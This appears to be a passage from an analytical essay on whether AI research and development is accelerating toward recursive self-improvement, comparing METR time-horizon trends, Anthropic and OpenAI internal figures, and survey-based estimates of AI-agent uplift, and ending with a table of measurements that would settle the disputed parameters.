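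Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with the Mythos preview, with no lasting change in pace. The acceleration became clear only when the company's unreleased models were included, so outsiders would have found it hard to see.

The report is stronger evidence that progress at Anthropic sped up than that a self-sustaining loop has begun. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes METR's warnings that the index covers easily checked tasks and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, saying it could help other developers. A one-off gain from better tools would leave the pace at about 1.9, while a self-sustaining loop would keep raising it. Because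 the current interval already extends to 2.8, a moderate further rise could go unnoticed for some time.

OpenAI's figures look different, showing growth only 17% faster than Epoch's estimate for leading models. Its internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 since late 2024, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The two companies' baselines differ, so the comparison is rough, but a general feedback loop should eventually appear at every company with similarly capable AI.

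OpenAI has also begun to publish figures, which Cunningham and colleagues lacked, on how much its researchers use AI agents. At list prices, its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, up 62% in a month. Total spending would be more useful than the median, because the heaviest tenth of users each spent at least $23,000 a day.

OpenAI's staff survey can be turned into a rough estimate of two other parameters. Asked what they would give up to keep their agents for three months, the median answers were 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. Suppose that agents multiply research effort by u, and that compute and labour combine as in the growth equation with σ equal to 1. Either sacrifice should then exactly cancel the benefit:

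u × 0.7^γ = 1 and u × 0.6^(1 − γ) = 1

The solution is a weight on compute (γ) of about 0.59 and an uplift (u) of about 1.23. If only staff mattered, giving up 40% of them would imply an uplift of 1.67. These estimates rest on the opinions of 101 employees, and METR's first trial showed how wrong such opinions can be. The calculation must also assume a value for σ, which OpenAI could estimate by randomly giving comparable teams different amounts of compute and recording how much they achieved.

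The table lists the measurements that would do most to fix the disputed parameters.

| Parameter | Measurement that would fix it | Does it exist? | Who could produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | Several readings a year on a suite with many long tasks | Partly | Independent evaluators |
| Acceleration of the trend | More than two years of such readings, with errors well below twofold | No | Independent evaluators, with access to unreleased models |
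| Threshold for an automated coder | Test horizons and success on real projects, for the same model at the same time | Partly | AI companies |
| Growth of uplift | The same randomised study, repeated every six months | No | Researchers, with employers willing to withhold AI from some staff |
| Research taste | Blind grading of research that AI has chosen and designed, repeated for each new model | Small tests only | Universities and evaluators |
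| Substitution between labour and compute (σ) | Comparable teams with randomly assigned amounts of compute | No | AI companies |
| Return to research | Yearly figures for staff, experiments, spending on AI agents and software efficiency | Partly | AI companies |
| Ceiling on the time horizon | Several readings in a row below the trend | Not until growth slows | Independent evaluators |

Existing data already allow a first check of the threshold. Lifland multiplied the length of real projects by 20 to convert it into a score on METR's test. METR reported an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for the Mythos preview in May, about 12 times the 16 minutes estimated for OpenAI's real tasks in October. If test horizons kept doubling every 4.2 months until October, the ratio would be about 26. Lifland's guess of 20 lies between these ratios, but the comparison mixes two companies' models and relies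 on the long extrapolation to 16 minutes. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI's models do worse on its employees' tasks than on METR's original ones, so OpenAI may already have the data to replace this guess with a measurement.
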